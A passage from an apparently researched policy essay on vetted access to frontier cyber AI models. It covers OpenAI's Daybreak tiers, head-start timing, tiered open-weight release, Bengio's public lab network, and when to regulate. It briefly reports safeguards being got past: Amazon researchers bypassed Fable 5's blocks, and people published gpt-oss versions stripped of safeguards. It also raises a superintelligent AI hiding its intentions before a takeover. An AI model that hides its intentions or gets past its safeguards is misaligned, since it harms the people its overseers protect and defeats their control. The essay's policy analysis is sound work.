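OpenAI's wider security effort, Daybreak, has two tiers of access: Blue for most defensive work, and Red for closely supervised work such as simulated attacks. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that security companies such as CrowdStrike and IBM can use the models on behalf of their customers, who never get direct access. A hospital without security staff can therefore benefit without passing a check itself, though it has to open its systems to a contractor. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

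Proving your identity doesn't guarantee access to the specialist model, which requires separate approval, according to jakubfras's independent guide, *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*. Applying for a subsidy through OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, guarantees neither money nor model access. When GPT-6 Cyber came out in November, it went first to some Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports security researchers' complaint that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A volunteer who shows her identity documents will meet fewer refusals, but she may still be using a weaker tool than she wants. Someone who can't show documents, or has good reason to stay anonymous, won't get the reduction in refusals.

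Users of the programme also give up some privacy. OpenAI wants to see how people use its permissive models, so it may restrict access for customers who want it to keep no records. That would affect investigators who handle stolen passwords, as Hugging Face's staff did in July.

The two companies' results are hard to compare because OpenAI doesn't seem to publish a ledger like Anthropic's. In April OpenAI credited its Codex Security tool with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws, but didn't say how many such flaws the tool had found. Anthropic's record may look worse partly because the company publishes more of it.

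OpenAI has tried to avoid overwhelming maintainers through *Patch the Planet* (2026), a project with the security company Trail of Bits in which engineers review findings before maintainers see them and help write the repairs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in the first week, along with 64 proposed code changes and 51 other reports across 19 projects. A proposed change isn't a fix until a maintainer accepts it. Reports of the largest number from GPT-6 Cyber also leave unclear whether the flaws were fixed. In The Vanguard USA's summary, CyberScoop describes 948 flaws in the Linux kernel as patched, while TechCrunch describes patches prepared for 948 potential issues.

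Some evidence comes from European agencies, though OpenAI partly selected what reached the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a November report by two EU cyber bodies that used several companies' models on 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. Poland's CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. The manufacturer released fixes, and the agency confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. Six flaws is a small number, but in this case every step from discovery to a blocked attack was checked.

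OpenAI's newest tools are supposed to shorten that chain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes agents that prepare fixes and others that test whether a fix blocks the attack, with engineers reviewing each change before adopting it. These tools could ease the bottleneck that has held back Glasswing, but they are too new to have a track record.

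### How long should a head start last?

Vetted access can also be temporary. Defenders get a capability first, and everyone else gets it on a set date or after the model passes a test. How long the head start should last depends on how long defenders need to install fixes on people's computers and how soon attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

The table follows one serious flaw as an example. Its first two figures are invented. The third is the average time that Anthropic reports for patching a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and the last is the usual wait between a patch and the publication of the flaw's details.

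| Step | Days needed | Days since the head start began |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 30 | 30 |
| Confirm and report it | 14 | 44 |
| Write a patch | 14 | 58 |
| Give users time to install it | 45 | 103 |

A head start of three and a half months would give defenders enough time to deal with this flaw. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within six to twelve months, which would be more than enough. A one-month head start would be too short even for a flaw that defenders found and reported on the first day, because 14 days for the patch and 45 for users to install it add up to 59 days.

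The table assumes that maintainers start on each flaw immediately, but most flaws wait in a queue. If a company waited for maintainers to clear Anthropic's open-source backlog, rivals would probably catch up first. Hospitals that take 16 months to install updates would need even longer. So a head start has to end before everything is safe, at the point where waiting longer would achieve too little.

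If defenders start with 100 serious flaws and fix half of those remaining every two months, they fix 50 in the first two months, 25 in the next two and about 12 in the two after that. The public loses the same amount from each two-month delay, so there is little reason to keep waiting once the repairs are nearly complete. The defenders' head start should also end if a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards, however many flaws remain, because attackers would no longer need the restricted model.

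Publishing a patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 flaws whose exploitation first became known in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For more than half of the flaws, that evidence therefore appeared after a 45-day installation period would have ended. But attackers had used 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, and a waiting period after the patch would not have prevented those attacks.

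The same figures contain no evidence that AI had made attacks much more common by June. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. Only one of the 14 was a flaw that Garrity could trace to Glasswing. This is mildly reassuring about vetted access, although most of the flaws found with AI's help were new, and attackers sometimes take years to exploit a flaw.

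Glasswing gave defenders a head start with no fixed end. Anthropic made general release conditional on better safeguards rather than on how many flaws had been fixed. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the project began, when few of the open-source flaws it had reported had patches. That was defensible because Fable 5 blocked most cyber work. But protection then depended on those blocks, and researchers at Amazon found a way past them within days.

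A fixed date tells people when a restriction will end and keeps a company from extending it for commercial reasons, but important repairs may not be finished by then. A test follows the danger more closely, but the gatekeeper may have an interest in the result. It seems best to combine them by releasing the model on a published date unless the gatekeeper shows that particular repairs need more time and that no comparable model is available.

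Giving selected companies a head start restricts liberty less than permanently limiting access, because everyone gets the model eventually. But if each new model reaches the public six months after it reaches those companies, the public is always six months behind.

### Opening weights in tiers

A head start works less well for open-weight models, because publishing the weights is irreversible. Özcan and colleagues propose deciding each release based on what the model can do in tests and which safeguards are available. Anyone could still download most models, though some might never be safe to release openly. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, the developer could give the weights only to credentialed researchers, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with health records. More people could use the model in a sandbox without receiving its weights.

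Testers would have to measure what a model can do after a hostile user has retrained it. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recounts that the company trained the model for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Other people have since published hundreds of versions without its safeguards. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba put out models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

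Those releases show the main weakness of a voluntary system. If one developer holds a model back and another publishes an equally capable one, the public still faces the danger and the careful developer loses customers. Özcan and colleagues therefore want government institutes to agree on thresholds and tests. But the United States and Britain were not among the 64 signatories that endorsed open-source AI for the public good at a Paris summit in February 2025, and that declaration involved far smaller commitments from governments than common limits would.

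The tier for credentialed researchers also carries a risk of leaks, which grows with the number of researchers. Suppose 1,000 researchers hold copies of a model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 63%. With 100 researchers, it is under 10%. Medical databases carry a similar risk, but a single leaked copy of a model would give everyone the capability that the tier was meant to contain. This tier therefore suits small groups, or models that would be only moderately harmful if leaked. A sandbox avoids this problem, but its users lose the privacy and independence that make open weights attractive.

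Safeguards built into a model's weights could let developers release more models openly. Researchers are working on ways to make dangerous knowledge hard to restore once a developer removes it, and to encrypt weights so that only authorised people can change them. Özcan and colleagues consider these methods promising but immature. Ordinary users can even weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to their own work. Until safeguards in the weights work reliably, the tiers depend mostly on what a model can do in tests.

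Tiered release leaves out people without credentials, including the volunteer and many researchers in poorer countries. It places no requirements on people who use models in the open tier, so it protects privacy better than a general ban on open weights would. If a government enforced the tiers, developers would need permission to publish, which would raise free-speech questions. No country seems to have tried the whole system, so the evidence comes from individual decisions like OpenAI's.

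### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio's *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* presents the network as a plan B in case regulation fails. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the independent non-profit labs, set common standards and perhaps pool their computing power and some of their funding. Bengio would also connect it to a global body such as the United Nations, so that a few rich countries don't keep all the power. He thinks companies are poor candidates for this work because investors want them to keep discoveries from competitors.

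The network would not require members of the public to show identity documents or let anyone read their conversations, but they would not get the strongest tools. The laboratories would work with national security agencies to deploy the defences, and would share safe and useful discoveries, for example in medicine.

Bengio wants to keep the defensive methods secret, which is in tension with his argument that democracies make safer decisions because they weigh many views. A laboratory whose work only a few insiders can examine loses some of that advantage, and voters can't judge whether it is defending them or spying on them.

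The laboratories could keep their methods secret but publish their budgets, their rules, the names of their directors and their serious accidents. Inspectors from each member country could see the rest and report to their own legislatures. National intelligence agencies work under similar arrangements, though inspectors have sometimes missed abuses. One captured government would find it harder to hide misconduct if several countries took part in inspections, but each additional inspector could also leak a method.

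Secrecy would also protect some defences better than others. A laboratory can hide how it searches for signs of an attack on its own computers, but not a patch or filter that millions of people have installed, because attackers can install and study it too. Outside experts could probably find more mistakes in these widely installed defences if the laboratory published the method.

The network also needs states to join, though Bengio would start with only a group of democracies. He would share some safety methods with every country, which gives governments an incentive to stay out, because they could benefit from the defences without paying for them. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is a precedent for starting small, since twelve European states founded it in 1954 without either superpower. But CERN didn't have to keep up with private companies, while Bengio's laboratories would have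 to match the best AI. If the United States stayed out, its companies would probably remain ahead, and the network would fail the condition of comparable capability. It could still give other democracies a second source of defensive AI if an American order cut them off.

Nobody has built such a network, and governments are currently turning to OpenAI instead. NATO's communications agency uses OpenAI's models for its defences, processing up to 300 billion tokens a month (a token is a small piece of text), and OpenAI also provides its cyber models to agencies in France, Germany and Poland. These agencies get a strong tool now, without years of negotiation. But they all depend on one company in one country, which is the single point of failure Bengio wants to avoid.

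### Before or after the first disaster

Governments would have to set up a network or a common system of tiers before any emergency. Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that for open weights it is better to wait. He observes that people resist even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster, then demand drastic action once one has begun, citing examples such as the September 11 attacks and Covid. He concludes that campaigners for early limits would use up their influence fighting a strong coalition and still lose. He would campaign early only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

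A takeover by a superintelligent AI meets his test. Such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready, so there might be no smaller disaster first, and researchers might need years to prepare. Hacking doesn't meet the test because, although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, he expects governments to ban the models long before the internet collapses. He would be shocked if defenders coped, but he thinks it is worth finding out, since people would then have kept the freedom that open weights give them.

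He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, though more hesitantly. Before AI makes attacks a thousand times as effective, it will make them twice as effective. A poisoning campaign that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he thinks even that would frighten governments into a ban.

His own strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no attack between the time AI could double an attack's death toll and the time it could multiply it a thousandfold. The table gives the probability of no attack in that period if attacks that people recognise as AI-assisted occur at random.

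| Time from doubling to a thousandfold | No warning, with one attack every two years | No warning, with two attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 22% | 0.2% |
| One year | 61% | 14% |
| Three months | 88% | 61% |

Going from twice to about a thousand times takes nine more doublings, so the top row corresponds to a doubling every four months. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent and more deadly, which would move the world from the middle column to the right-hand one. That shift helps a lot if progress takes years, but much less if it takes months. An attack can also serve as a warning only if investigators trace it to AI, and they may never learn which model a poisoner consulted.

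His second reply is that hacking alone will get people's attention. The attack on Hugging Face, one of his examples of how people react to disasters, is an early test of this. It caused alarm, but three days after OpenAI admitted its part, Nvidia, Microsoft and others published their letter supporting open weights, and in December American companies could still publish them. Because closed models carried out the attack and nobody died, it doesn't show how governments would respond to a deadly attack with an open model. But it does show that a serious incident may not lead to the limit people expected.

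A ban passed after a disaster would also leave attackers with the best model published before the ban took effect. If progress is slow, that model would be only a little more dangerous than the one involved in the disaster, but if the danger doubles every four months and legislators take a year to act, it would be eight times as dangerous. Waiting for a disaster before passing a ban therefore works best when progress is slow, which is also when a small disaster is most likely to come before a large one.

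Özcan and colleagues share Alexander's prediction that one major misuse could end openness, but they draw the opposite conclusion: people who value open models should agree on standards now, while they can still influence those standards. Testing methods and thresholds take time to develop, and a government that had them ready could restrict the dangerous models after an attack instead of banning all open models.

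The case for starting early, by Alexander's test, is strongest for Bengio's network. The network is mainly meant to defend people against a rogue AI more intelligent than they are. Alexander doesn't expect a smaller disaster to come first with that danger, and governments would need years to build the network.
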